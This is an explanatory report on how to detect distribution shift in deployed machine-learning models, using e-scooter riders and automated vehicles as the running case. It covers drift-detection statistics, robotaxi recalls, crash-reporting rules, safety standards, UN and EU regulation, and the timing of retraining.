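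Most label-free monitors rely on the looser assumption that changes in P(y|x) tend to come with changes in P(x), according to *Time to Retrain?* (2024). This is reasonable for e-scooters, which changed both the look of street scenes and the speed of upright people. It fails for the German law of June 2019, which changed the correct label for a photograph overnight.

*Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) considers a company that has used labels to check for drift many times but can no longer afford them. The company can use its old results to learn which changes in the inputs accompanied actual drift. This assumes that future drift will resemble earlier drift, which may not be true when a new kind of vehicle causes it.

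### Watching the error rate

When labels do arrive, a monitor can simply follow the model's errors. The Drift Detection Method (DDM), introduced by Gama, Medas and colleagues, in *Learning with Drift Detection*, is one of the best-known ways to do this. After i labelled cases, it calculates the share of errors so far, pᵢ, and its standard deviation:

sᵢ = √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / i)

DDM stores the values of p and s from the moment when their sum was lowest, as p_min and s_min. It then applies two thresholds:

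- a warning when pᵢ + sᵢ reaches p_min + 2 × s_min
- an alarm when pᵢ + sᵢ reaches p_min + 3 × s_min.

The cases between the warning and the alarm become the training data for a new model.

Gama and colleagues tested DDM on artificial data in which the correct answers changed every 1,000 examples, often by swapping the two classes. These changes were large and sudden, which made them the easiest kind to detect. On one such dataset, a decision tree ended with an error of 49% without DDM and 8% with it. On census data from a single date, where nothing should have changed, DDM raised no alarm.

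DDM is much less sensitive to a small group with a high error rate. Suppose a motion predictor has been wrong in 5% of its first 10,000 encounters. Then s is 0.22 percentage points, and the alarm threshold is about 5.65%. If scooter riders arrive and raise the overall error to 5.4%, the running average climbs slowly towards 5.4%, so DDM never raises an alarm, apart from chance fluctuations.

Running DDM on scooter riders alone would not help either. DDM compares the current error rate with the lowest rate earlier in the same series, so if a quarter of the forecasts for riders have been wrong from the start, 25% becomes the baseline. Developers need to compare a new group with a fixed standard, such as the 5% error rate they accept for everyone else.

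ADWIN, by Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, replaces the running average with a window of recent cases whose length changes. It splits the window into an older and a newer part at many different points, and discards the older part when the two averages differ by more than a threshold. In the basic version the threshold is

ε = √((1/n₀ + 1/n₁) × ln(4n/δ) / 2)

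where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of cases in the two parts, n is their sum and δ sets the rate of false alarms. The window grows while nothing changes and shrinks soon after a large change, so nobody has to guess its length in advance.

This threshold is conservative. With 10,000 cases in each part and δ = 0.05, the two error rates must differ by 3.8 percentage points. Accounting for the low variance of rare errors lowers the threshold to about 1.8 points, still more than four times the rise in the error rate that scooter riders cause in the example.

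An error rate can also stay the same while the data change. If forecasts improve for cyclists and get worse for scooter riders, the two effects may cancel out. For this reason, *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) advises against relying on a model's errors to find changes in the data.

### Checking every day without too many false alarms

An ordinary significance test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time someone runs it, so a team that runs an independent test every day has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm within 30 days.

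Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, designed a test that developers can run as often as they like. It calculates an upper limit for the model's error on old data and a lower limit for its error in use, allowing for chance in both. It raises an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper one by more than a tolerance that the developers choose. The lower limit is designed to hold across all checks together, so the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most a preset level, δ, even if the monitor runs for years. The test also works when labels arrive late or in batches.

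When conditions keep changing, the test tracks the average error since deployment, which responds slowly to a shift. If the error rate is 5% for 300 days and then jumps to 15%, the average is still only 5.9% a month later.

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, monitor the current error instead, by a method called testing by betting. The monitor starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and bets that the error rate is above a limit ε. After each case its wealth becomes

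M_new = M_old × (1 + λ(z − ε))

where z is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct forecast, and λ is the size of the bet, which may depend only on earlier cases. The monitor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/δ.

With ε = 5% and λ = 4, an error multiplies the wealth by 4.8, and a correct forecast multiplies it by 0.8. If the true error rate is exactly 5%, the average factor is 0.05 × 4.8 + 0.95 × 0.8 = 1, so the bet is fair. Someone who starts with 1 and makes only fair bets, without going into debt, has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20. An alarm at 20 therefore keeps the chance of a false alarm at or below 5%, however long the monitor runs. If the monitor follows only scooter riders and a quarter of the forecasts for them are wrong, the wealth reaches 20 after 13 to 20 riders on average.

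A fixed bet loses money while the model does well. After a good year almost nothing would be left, and the monitor would take a long time to recover when conditions changed. Timans and colleagues adjust the bet to the observed error rate, so that the monitor stops betting while that rate is below the limit, and can also make the monitor forget old cases. They tested the method on image classification, turbine data and satellite images. The satellite images covered 16 years, and the model was trained on the first 11. A simple running average raised too many false alarms. The betting monitor stayed within its promised false-alarm rate and, on the satellite images, had the shortest detection delay of the methods that did so.

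### A few labels and many unlabelled cases

Labels are often scarce because people have to supply them. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) notes that labels in health care may be late, expensive or unavailable. One compromise is to label a small sample and use a second model to predict the rest.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use the true labels to correct the error estimate based on the second model's guesses. Suppose the deployed model has an error rate of 8% on 15,000 unlabelled cases, judged by the guessed labels. On another 1,000 cases with true labels, its error rate is 6%, but the guessed labels give 9%. The guessed labels overstate the error by 3 points in these cases, so the corrected estimate is 8 − 3 = 5%.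 The correction works on average even if the second model is poor, though poor guesses make the estimate less precise.

In one experiment, images became gradually noisier, and at each step the monitor received one labelled and 15 unlabelled images. The average error passed the permitted limit at step 600. The monitor that used both kinds of image raised an alarm at about step 760, and one that used only the labelled images did so at about step 800. A monitor without any labels raised no alarm during the test. The unlabelled images shortened the delay from about 200 steps to about 160, a useful but modest improvement. The team had allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm.

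In a second experiment, which monitored a language model answering questions, alarms came earlier with a better second model. They came at step 450 on average with GPT-4.1 and at step 509 with a small open model. A strong general-purpose model could also serve as the second model for street images, as long as people continue to label some of them.

### Comparing old and new inputs

A team with no labels at all can use a two-sample test to find out whether P(x) has changed. One version trains a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones. If it is right clearly more than half the time on cases it has not seen, the two sets differ. Another version, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), uses a measure k of the similarity between two inputs:

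MMD² = average k(old, old) + average k(new, new) − 2 × average k(old, new)

The result is close to zero if old and new inputs resemble each other as much as inputs within each set do. For images, developers usually compare embeddings (lists of numbers that a network calculates to summarise an image) because individual pixels vary too much.

SafeML, another method of this kind, compares how values are distributed in the training data and in use. In *Case study on the use of the SafeML approach*, Bergler, Tavakoli Kolagari and Lundqvist tested it on nuImages, a set of 93,000 labelled street images. They cut out the objects, trained a network to sort them into 23 classes and calculated five statistical distances between the training and test images of each class. The network's average accuracy was 91%. Road barriers had the lowest accuracy, 76%, and unusually large distances, which Bergler and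 colleagues attribute to the variety of objects in that class. They conclude that a car could use the method to check itself for concept shift.

The experiment does not support that conclusion, because the test images were a random part of the same dataset, with no later period and no new kind of road user. A correlation across classes suggests that varied classes are harder to recognise, but not that the distance will rise when a class changes over time. The study also set no alarm threshold, and the software was too slow to run in a moving car.

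Scooter riders would be hard to find this way in any case. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, one of the five, is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 2% of the objects labelled "pedestrian" are scooter riders, the cumulative distribution for pedestrians can move by at most 0.02, even if riders look completely different from walkers. With n new images and a very large training set, the usual 5% significance threshold is about 1.36/√n, and it falls to 0.02 only at around 4,600 images.

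### Disagreement between models

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) proposes a monitor called D3M that ignores changes in the inputs unless they make the model's answers doubtful. D3M creates many slightly different versions of the model's last layer, all plausible given the training data, and finds the one that disagrees most often with the original model on new data. If that rate of disagreement is unusually high compared with the rates on old data, D3M raises an alarm.

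The team compared D3M with other monitors on three datasets in which models were known to lose accuracy: heart-disease records from different hospitals, a newly collected version of a standard set of photographs, and tissue images from different hospitals. The table gives the share of tests in which each monitor raised an alarm after 50 unlabelled cases. The false-alarm rate was set at 10%, so results near 10% are no better than chance.

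| Monitor | Heart disease | Photographs | Tissue images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier that separates old from new | 98% | 4% | 59% |
| MMD with a learned similarity measure | 27% | 5% | 69% |
| Comparison of the model's outputs | 46% | 12% | 87% |
| Distance from training embeddings | 66% | 4% | 89% |
| Uncertainty of several networks | 64% | 68% | 82% |
| Detectron (disagreement, needs the training data) | 82% | 83% | 96% |
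| D3M (disagreement) | 69% | 74% | 99% |

The classifier was the best monitor for the heart-disease records but useless for the photographs, whose shift was subtle. The disagreement methods did well on all three, although D3M's results on the heart-disease records varied widely between training runs. With only 10 cases, no monitor detected the shift in the heart-disease records or the photographs more than 40% of the time.

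Disagreement still depends only on the inputs, so it cannot distinguish world A from world B. It could also miss scooter riders if every version of the model mistakes them for people on foot.

### Scores for single inputs

An out-of-distribution score measures how unusual a single input is, so a system can react immediately. Two common scores are the distance between the input's embedding and the embeddings of the training data, and the model's confidence (the highest probability it assigns to any category).

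Hodge and colleagues distinguish between inputs outside the conditions developers designed a system for and inputs within those conditions that the model never learned. For a car sold in Europe, a Chinese traffic sign is the first kind and a rare European sign is the second. An e-scooter on a city street is also the second kind, so a check that the car is in the right city, in daylight and in good weather would not flag it.

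Confidence is an unreliable guide because neural networks can be confidently wrong. YOLOv3, the older detector in the Indianapolis test, labelled most scooter riders as persons. If it did so with its usual confidence, a score based on confidence would not have distinguished them from ordinary pedestrians. Ferreira and colleagues argue that unusual inputs can be safe and familiar ones dangerous, and they recommend judging such monitors by how well they find wrong predictions rather than unusual inputs.

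Developers can also use a model's confidence to estimate its overall accuracy. Garg and colleagues propose a method called Average Thresholded Confidence. Suppose that a model is wrong in 5% of old labelled cases. Developers find the confidence level that 5% of those cases fall below, say 0.7. If 9% of new cases fall below 0.7, the estimated error rate is 9%. Across various image and text datasets, the method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

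The method assumes that the share of low-confidence cases continues to match the share of errors. In world B the confidence scores are the same as in world A, so the estimate stays at 4% while the true error is 28%. The method also can't account for most objects that a detector misses, because they usually have no confidence score.

### Shifts that do no harm

An input monitor raises alarms about many changes that do not matter. Suppose night images rise from 10% to 10.5% of a fleet's recordings as autumn begins. A one-sided 5% test has an 80% chance of detecting this increase with about 22,600 images, which a fleet could record in minutes. If the detector works equally well at night, the alarm is a waste of time. As a team collects more data, smaller and less important changes become statistically significant.

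Podkopaev and Ramdas call such shifts benign. In their example, two classes are well separated and one falls from 70% of cases to 30%, but a model that could separate them before still can. They conclude that developers should test for a rise in error rather than for a shift.

Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict whether patients would die within 14 days, then tested it on records from each later half-year. Its performance hardly fell. D3M rarely raised an alarm, while the other monitors did so more often. When the team trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and added older patients to the test data, performance fell, and all the monitors detected the change.

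False alarms waste time and may lead people to stop taking alarms seriously. But a team that ignores every shift until errors rise has to wait for labels.

### When the label arrives by itself

DDM and the betting test require an input, then a decision, then the correct answer. Motion prediction suits them because the car's own sensors record the correct answer a few seconds after each forecast.

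World B is therefore easy to detect. The snapshots taken at the kerb do not distinguish the two worlds, but the next 3 seconds of recording do. With a limit of 5%, an error rate of 28% would trigger the betting monitor after a few dozen pedestrians at most.

Teams also do not have to wait for the full forecast period. Sanderink monitored a model that ranks shares by their expected return over 20 trading days. Scores based on the model's uncertainty barely distinguished good days from bad ones, with an AUROC of about 0.55. A monitor that used early, partial returns reached 0.796. Similarly, a team could compare the first second of a road user's path with the forecast for that second.

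These automatic labels have gaps. A rider who disappears behind a van has no recorded position 3 seconds later, and riders who weave through traffic probably disappear more often than those who keep to a cycle lane. The car's own actions also affect the labels. If it brakes, a pedestrian who would otherwise have waited may cross, so developers should record what the car did along with each error.

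A larger gap is that a monitor of forecasting errors misses any object the detector misses, because the system forecasts the movement of only those objects it has detected and tracked. In the Indianapolis test, such a monitor could have shown an excellent error rate while leaving out every rider YOLOv3 missed, nearly a fifth of the total.

Developers can find some missed objects afterwards. If the detector first detects a rider at 20 metres, developers can trace the rider back through the recording to 60 metres, where the detector should perhaps have found them. Lidar may also have registered something that the camera software missed. Someone has to look through the recordings to find riders that no part of the system detected.

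### How many encounters it takes

Even with automatic labels, a team may have to wait a long time for an alarm if it watches only the overall error. To detect a rise from p₀ to p₁ with a one-sided 5% test and an 80% chance of success, it needs approximately

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

labelled encounters. In the earlier example, scooter riders made up 2% of encounters and raised the overall error from 5% to 5.4%. The formula gives about 18,800 encounters.

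Now suppose the team counts riders separately and compares their error rate with 5%. The formula is too rough for so few cases, but exact binomial probabilities are easy to calculate. Sixteen riders are enough if the team raises an alarm at three or more errors. The chance of an alarm is then 4.3% if the true error rate is 5%, and 80% if it is 25%. If riders make up 2% of encounters, the team needs about 800 encounters to see 16 of them.

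The advantage is even larger when a new vehicle is still rare. In the following table, the error rate is always 25% for riders and 5% for everyone else.

| Riders' share of encounters | Overall error | Encounters needed, overall error | Encounters needed, riders counted separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.02% | 7.4 million | 16,000 |
| 0.5% | 5.1% | 296,000 | 3,200 |
| 2% | 5.4% | 18,800 | 800 |
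| 10% | 7.0% | 820 | 160 |

If the riders' share of encounters halves, a team needs twice as many encounters to detect the shift when it counts riders separately, but roughly four times as many when it tracks the overall error. This is because the rise in overall error is proportional to the riders' share, and the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of that rise.

A large fleet could collect 7.4 million encounters, but its operator could not conclude anything from a rise of 0.02 percentage points in overall error, because a week of rain or a new delivery route could easily change it by more than that. Such causes are much less likely to explain a rise from 5% to 25% in a single group's error.

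The figures apply to a single test on independent encounters. Ten forecasts for the same rider, or for ten riders at the same awkward junction, provide less information than ten unrelated ones, so real samples need to be larger.

Monitoring many groups also produces more false alarms. If the team tests 50 groups at the 5% level, an average of 2.5 will trigger an alarm by chance. A simple correction is to test each group at the 0.1% level. The team then needs 40 riders and at least eight errors among them. If riders make up 2% of encounters, that takes about 2,000 encounters, which is still about a ninth of the number needed to detect the shift from the overall error.

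### Groups that nobody has listed

One objection is that a team can count scooter riders separately only if it already knows they exist and the software can recognise them. In 2016 no one would have put them on a list of 50 groups, and the next new vehicle will not be on today's list either.

One approach is to use a clustering algorithm to group errors with similar features, such as posture, position, embedding and observed speed. In the earlier example, 10,000 encounters produce 540 forecasting errors, of which 50 involve scooter riders. Many of those riders would appear as "persons" who covered 15 metres in 3 seconds when the forecast was about 4 metres. They could form a cluster even though the software has no category for them, and anyone who watched a few of the recordings would recognise the scooters at once.

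Searching for bad clusters also turns up groups that have many errors only by chance. Among 1,000 groups of 16 encounters, each with a true error rate of 5%, about 43 will contain three or more errors. The team should therefore define the clusters on one week's data and test them on the next week's. Only about two of those 43 groups would have three or more errors again, whereas a group with a true error rate of 25% would do so 80% of the time.

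Clustering works only on recorded errors, so it leaves out missed objects. It also depends on the chosen features. If these describe only the time of day and the weather, errors involving scooter riders will be spread across all the clusters.

Novelty scores, which measure how unusual an input is, need no labels and could identify a new vehicle before it causes any errors. Suppose a score flags half of all scooter riders and 1% of other road users. If scooter riders make up 2% of 10,000 encounters, the flagged cases include 100 riders and 98 others, so about half of what an annotator reviews shows a scooter. At a 0.1% share, there are 5 riders among about 105 flagged cases. An annotator could still review these in an afternoon, but would have to realise that five scooters among a hundred carnival costumes, mobility aids and odd reflections are the start of a shift. Grouping the flagged cases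 by similarity would help, because scooters resemble one another and reflections mostly don't.

Novelty scores miss a new group that looks ordinary to the model. Error clusters can still reveal that group if its members move in unexpected ways. Together the two methods cover more than either alone, but neither finds a rider whom the detector misses and whose surroundings look normal. To find such riders, annotators have to check a random sample of recordings. If riders are 2% of road users and the detector misses 18% of them, as YOLOv3 did, annotators will find one missed rider for about every 280 road users they check. If riders are only 0.1% of road users, annotators will have to check more than 5,000 road users for each missed rider they find.

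## Monitoring vehicles in service, and the duties to do it

A company that puts automated vehicles on the road has to argue that they are safe, and the argument depends on who else uses the road. The company usually presents it as a safety case, a structured chain of arguments backed by documents and test results. Hodge and colleagues call this the most widely used way to decide whether an autonomous system is safe enough. Someone has to approve the safety case before deployment, and the company has to keep it valid for as long as the system is in use.

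### What a safety case assumes

In a safety case, the company lists the ways the vehicle could hurt someone, works out how each component could contribute, and sets requirements for that component. For example, it might require the detector to find 99% of pedestrians within 50 metres, then present test results as evidence that the detector does.

The evidence holds only for the operational design domain, the conditions in which the developers intend the vehicle to drive, and the company makes no claim of safety outside it. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) quotes the car industry's usual definition, from the engineering association SAE. It includes restrictions on environment, place and time of day, and the presence or absence of "certain traffic or roadway characteristics".

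A domain defined by place, speed limit and weather can stay the same while its road users change. A San Francisco street with a 35 mph limit that met such a definition in 2016 still met it in 2019, when people were riding rental scooters there. Test results from 2016 would have provided almost no evidence about those riders, so a safety case based on them would have had a gap even though the vehicle never left its domain.

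The SAE definition allows developers to define the domain partly by its road users, so they could exclude streets with e-scooters. The vehicle would then have to recognise e-scooters to detect that it had left its domain, and in a city full of them it would rarely be within that domain. Such exclusions also work only for types of vehicle that the developers have thought of. Abrecht and colleagues argue that nobody can list every relevant property of the world, so a domain can only be a coarse description.

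A change in traffic can weaken a safety case even when the vehicle handles every road user as well as before. Safety engineers commonly calculate risk as exposure (how often a hazard arises) multiplied by severity. Suppose a company accepts a hazard because it arises once in 10 million kilometres. If traffic changes and the hazard arises ten times as often, the risk is ten times as high, although neither the vehicle nor its domain has changed.

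### An early warning from safety engineers

Engineers at the car-parts supplier Bosch described this problem early on. In *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning*, Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020) listed nine concerns about neural networks that interpret a vehicle's surroundings, the second of which was "distributional shift over time". They wrote that even a perfect algorithm would go out of date because the world keeps changing, for instance when manufacturers release vehicles that look different. They concluded that companies need countermeasures that work throughout a product's lifetime.

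Willers and colleagues proposed two measures. The first was to make the network's confidence reliable, so that the vehicle can react cautiously to inputs that produce low confidence. The second was continuous updating, in which vehicles send unusual data to a data centre, where developers train and check a new version before installing it in the fleet. They preferred this to letting each car learn on its own, because a car has little computing power for checking what it has learned and few or no correct labels to learn from.

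Abrecht and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the 2020 paper, expanded the list to fourteen concerns and used the unforeseen arrival of e-scooters as an example of shift. They distinguish such changes in the world from mismatches that developers create, for example by training on images from a different camera. A careful team can find these mismatches before release, but it can find changes in the world only by monitoring what happens afterwards.

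Their paper also explains why a wrong label does not always put anyone in danger. A gap in the training data leaves a weakness in the network, and a particular scene can then trigger a wrong output. The danger depends on how the vehicle uses that output. If the network mistakes an unfamiliar stop sign for another sign that also requires stopping, the vehicle still stops. A rider whom the software takes for a pedestrian may be safe in front of a car that waits for both pedestrians and riders, but much less safe beside a car about to turn across the rider's path.

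Both papers rely on engineering experience and do not measure how often shift has led to accidents. Willers and colleagues also concede that nobody knows when a company has done enough about a given concern, because the right threshold often cannot be calculated.

### A scooter rider beside a stopped robotaxi

On 8 May 2025 an e-scooter rider in San Francisco ran into a stopped, empty robotaxi. Zoox, the Amazon subsidiary that owned the robotaxi, described the crash in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), a filing with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. The rider fell right next to the vehicle, which then started to move. It did not touch the rider, whose minor injuries came from the collision.

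Zoox paused all its driverless operations and reported the crash to the regulator the next day. Within a week it had confirmed the cause, changed the software and tested the change in simulation and on vehicles. On 21 May, after further safety checks, it finished installing the new software on all affected vehicles in use on public roads, and resumed operations. The recall covered 270 vehicles, including test cars with drivers.

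The stated cause was that when the vehicle was stopped or moving at less than 0.5 m/s, its software could lose track of a person lying at certain spots immediately beside it, and the vehicle could then drive off. Zoox said the risk did not arise at higher speeds because the software was very unlikely to lose track of someone while the vehicle was moving, and because, if a collision had put the person there, a separate system would detect the impact and alert the staff who assist vehicles remotely.

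Under this explanation, the same fault could have affected a pedestrian who fainted in the same place, so the recall is not evidence that Zoox's training data lacked e-scooters or that the software mistook the rider for something else. The training data may have had too few examples of people lying close to the vehicle, the sensors may have had a poor view of the ground there, or the software may have stopped tracking people too readily. More scooter recordings would not necessarily help with any of these problems.

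The crash did expose a gap in coverage, a combination of posture, position and speed that the software could not handle reliably. Zoox had been installing the affected versions since August 2024, so the fault may have been on the road for nine months before one crash revealed it. If more people ride scooters, more of them will probably fall beside cars, so a gap in handling this once very rare hazard could become more important.

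Hodge and colleagues recommend that developers decide in advance what to do immediately after an alert, how to assess the problem and how to correct it. Zoox did all three within two weeks, but only after a collision alerted it to the problem.

### Signals from the fleet

Operators can use several signals that arrive before anyone is hurt. Each has its own blind spot.

| Signal | What it can reveal | What it misses |
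|---|---|---|
| Hard braking | Someone came closer, or moved faster, than the vehicle expected | People the vehicle never detected, because it does not brake for them |
| Remote-assistance requests | Scenes in which the software is unsure or stuck | Confident mistakes, such as a rider labelled "pedestrian" |
| Disagreement between sensors | An object that lidar registers but the camera software does not | Mistakes common to all sensors, and anything outside their view |
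| Forecast errors | Road users who move in unexpected ways | People the software does not detect or stops tracking |
| Crash reports | Collisions, including those with people the software missed | Near misses, and hazards that have not yet caused a crash |

The first four signals depend heavily on what the vehicle's sensors and software detect. A monitor of forecast errors would probably have recorded nothing unusual once the Zoox software lost track of the fallen rider, because there was no longer a forecast to check. Impact sensors, complaints from people outside the vehicle, and human review of randomly chosen recordings do not have this weakness.

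Hard braking is perhaps the most useful early sign of a new kind of road user. If the software forecasts a scooter rider's path as if the rider were walking, the rider arrives sooner than forecast and the vehicle has to brake late and hard. But most hard braking has other causes, and an update that makes the vehicle brake more gently will reduce the number of hard stops even if its forecasts are no better. A team should therefore compare periods when the vehicles ran the same software, and look separately at braking for people who moved faster than walking pace.

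Counts of remote-assistance requests have a similar problem, because they also depend on the software's threshold for sending a request. If developers lower the confidence a vehicle needs to proceed alone, requests will fall and some real difficulties will go unrecorded.

A second Zoox recall shows that an operator can find faults without a crash. In August 2025 a robotaxi made a wide right turn and stopped partly in the opposing lane. Zoox then searched its fleet's data and by early December had found 62 cases in which a vehicle crossed a lane line unnecessarily at or near a junction, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025). None led to a collision. The causes included double-parked vehicles that the software had mislabelled, unexpected changes of route and clumsy attempts to avoid blocking cross traffic.

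Zoox corrected some of these causes in a November update and more in a December update, almost four months after the first event. Its response to the case of the fallen rider had taken 13 days. The lane crossings understandably took longer, since they had several causes and Zoox had to collect enough cases to separate them. A shift in traffic would probably look more like the second recall, with many minor events that have different causes and no obvious starting point.

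A count like 62 is also hard to interpret without knowing how many junctions the vehicles crossed. The two recalls covered 270 and 332 vehicles, so if each vehicle had driven the same distance and performed equally well, the larger fleet would have produced 23% more events. To detect a shift, an operator needs the number of events per encounter, preferably for each kind of road user.

Crash counts are usually too small for an operator to detect a change in traffic quickly. Suppose a fleet has one crash with a scooter rider every five months, and a change in how people ride doubles that rate. With a one-sided 5% test, the operator would need nearly four years of data for an 80% chance of detecting the increase. By then the scooters, the streets and the software would all have changed again.

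### Crash reports and recalls in the United States

American law concentrates on crashes and defects. An order first issued by the regulator, NHTSA, in 2021 requires the companies it names to report certain crashes in which an automated driving system was active during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it. Under the current rules, set out in NHTSA's *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a company has five days to report a crash if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag opened, a vehicle needed towing or a vulnerable road user was hit.

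Less serious crashes that damage property go into a monthly report if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, if no other vehicle was involved, or if the automated vehicle struck another vehicle or an object. The regulator expects about 5,400 reportable crashes a year from automated driving systems, about half of them in the five-day category.

The order defines a vulnerable road user as anyone who is not inside a motor vehicle with more than three wheels. This definition covers e-scooter riders without naming them, and it would also cover riders of most small vehicles invented in the future. A detector with a fixed set of categories has no equivalent catch-all category.

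The order covers only crashes. If the rider in San Francisco had fallen beside the robotaxi without hitting it, there might have been nothing to report, although the fault would have been the same. The 62 lane crossings were not crashes either. The regulator learned about them through its contact with Zoox, which later filed a recall.

A manufacturer must issue a recall when it or the regulator finds a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety. This gives companies a strong reason to investigate an event like the one in May 2025, but the duty applies only once someone has identified a defect. Neither duty requires a company to check whether its training data still match current traffic.

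Sanders and Karpinski noted in 2021 that no universal collection of crash data existed for either automated vehicles or small electric ones, so researchers had to piece together medical and police records. The order partly fills the gap for automated vehicles. Its future depends on whether the government renews its permission to collect the data, which began in March 2023 and ran for three years. The regulator applied for a three-year reinstatement after receiving fourteen comments on its plans, according to the US Department of Transportation.

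### Standards for the operating phase

Technical standards go further than American law, although they are generally voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. ISO 21448, one of the three most relevant here, covers hazards that arise when a system works as built but its abilities fall short, such as when a detector with no broken parts fails to recognise a rider. Abrecht and colleagues summarise two of its requirements. Before release, the company must show that the remaining risk from unknown situations is acceptable. During operation, it must monitor vehicles in the field to check its estimate of that risk and to find new risks as the surroundings change.

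The second requirement addresses almost exactly the situation created by the arrival of e-scooters. It also makes the first requirement less demanding than it may seem, because the company's estimate of unknown risks does not have to be right forever.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, is organised around the safety case. Companies that follow it choose measurable indicators that would show if an assumption in the case had stopped being true, and use field data to keep the case up to date. For the assumption that nearly everyone on the pavement is walking, a suitable indicator might be the share of people there who move faster than 3 m/s. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies safety engineering to AI in road vehicles and covers the data used in development and the system's behaviour in operation. According to Abrecht and colleagues, the Bosch engineers' lists of concerns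 were one influence on it.

All three let the company decide what to measure and how much change to tolerate. This is sensible, since a delivery robot and a motorway lorry need different limits, but a company could follow the procedure carefully and still choose indicators that would not change when a new type of vehicle appeared on the roads.

### United Nations rules on automated driving

A United Nations forum on vehicle regulations adopted the first worldwide rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers will have to run an audited safety management system throughout the product's life, show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk, and continuously monitor and report how it performs on the road (UN News, 2026).

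The rules rely more on these duties than on fixed pass-or-fail tests, as Japan's representative explained in a session recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This is an advantage when streets change, because a fixed track test can go out of date just as an old test dataset can. However, an authority has to judge whether a manufacturer's arguments and monitoring are good enough, which is harder than reading a test result.

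There are two versions, because countries belong to different treaties. The first, draft UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals. It was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) sent it to the treaty's members on 30 July, giving them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth object, it will take effect at the end of January 2027, except in countries that have objected or have said they will not apply it yet.

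The second version is a global technical regulation under a treaty to which the United States belongs, and it also includes a safety case and monitoring after deployment. But it does not bind manufacturers directly, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Each country is expected to start the process of adopting all or part of the regulation into its own rules, and can give notice if it decides it cannot. China's representative has described a national regulation that builds on the draft and adds more detailed provisions.

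How well this monitoring detects a shift will depend on what manufacturers have to report. If they report only collisions per million kilometres, a new group of road users that makes up 2% of encounters will barely change the figure, just as it barely changes an overall error rate.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has the most explicit legal requirement for representative data. Article 10 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to use training, validation and test data that are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. The data must also take into account the particular setting where people will use the system. Article 15 requires the system to be appropriately accurate and robust throughout its life. Under Article 72, providers must collect and analyse data on how the system performs once it is on the market.

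The three articles complement one another. A provider could have satisfied Article 10 with street recordings from 2016 if the system had gone on sale that year. By 2019 those recordings would have been out of date, and the duties that mattered would have been to maintain accuracy and monitor performance.

None of this applies in full yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems, including Articles 10 and 15, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas of use, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety law. The postponement does not mention the chapter containing Article 72, but that article concerns only high-risk systems, and the rules that define these are among those postponed, so it can hardly have much effect sooner. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on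 monitoring plans, with a voluntary template.

Even then, the three articles will not apply directly to cars. Only a few of the Act's provisions apply to vehicles that need type approval (official permission to sell a model), and Articles 10, 15 and 72 are not among them. Instead, the European Commission's *Article 109* amends the EU's law on vehicle safety to require the Commission to take into account the section of the Act that contains Articles 10 and 15 when it writes detailed rules for AI safety components in vehicles.

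"Take into account" is weaker than "apply", and that section does not include Article 72. Lawmakers were more specific about machinery, which the 2026 amendment moved into the same group as cars. The Commission must write the relevant requirements, including Article 72, into machinery law by August 2028. For vehicles, monitoring depends on type-approval law. Under existing European Union rules for fully automated vehicles, manufacturers report data from vehicles in use to the approval authorities.

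The Act may affect other parts of city traffic more directly. Its listed areas of use include safety components in the management of road traffic, so the software that controls traffic lights could be subject to all three articles from December 2027. Under the 2026 amendment, a system does not have a safety function if its provider intends it only to improve efficiency or performance, which may describe a controller that merely shortens queues. But the controller can still count as a safety component if its failure would endanger people, and its provider would then need data that also represent the scooter riders at the junction.

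## When to retrain, and on what data

When a drift monitor raises an alarm, developers still have to decide whether retraining is worthwhile. Retraining takes new recordings, labels, computing time and safety tests, and the new model may be worse than the old one. Keeping the old model can lead to wrong forecasts, late braking and possibly injuries. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) calls the loss from keeping an old model the staleness cost and measures it on the inputs the model receives in use. This cost can therefore rise even if the relationship the model learned has not changed, for instance when a fleet starts to serve a district with many of the cases the model handles worst.

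Some teams retrain on a schedule, such as once a month, and others wait for an alarm. A team can also adjust the model slightly after every new labelled example.

### The best fixed interval

Suppose that the staleness cost grows steadily, so that a model t days old costs a × t dollars a day more than a new one. Over an interval of T days this adds up to aT²/2, or aT/2 per day on average. If each retraining costs C, it adds C/T per day:

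average daily cost = C/T + aT/2

A longer interval makes the first term smaller and the second larger. The cost is lowest where the derivative, −C/T² + a/2, is zero:

T = √(2C/a)
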